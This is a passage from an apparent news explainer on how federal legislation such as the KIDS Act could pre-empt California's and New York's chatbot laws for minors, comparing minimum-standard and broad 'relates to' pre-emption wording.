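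Congress is the bigger threat to state laws because it can pre-empt them directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A narrower clause in a children's safety bill might have a better chance of passing. The KIDS Act would create a federal chatbot standard that includes breaks after three hours and mental health safeguards, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

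The effect of such a standard would depend on a few words:

- **A minimum standard** would let states add stricter rules, so both chatbot laws could survive.
- **A ban on state laws about the same matters** could remove California's one-hour session limit, because the federal bill also deals with breaks. New York's flattery ban might remain, since the federal standard has no obvious equivalent.
- **A ban on any state law that "relates to" the federal one** could remove most of both laws. The House version of the Kids Online Safety Act, introduced in December 2025, used wording of this kind.

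With the broadest wording, minors in California could lose a firm limit after one hour and get a federal break after three.
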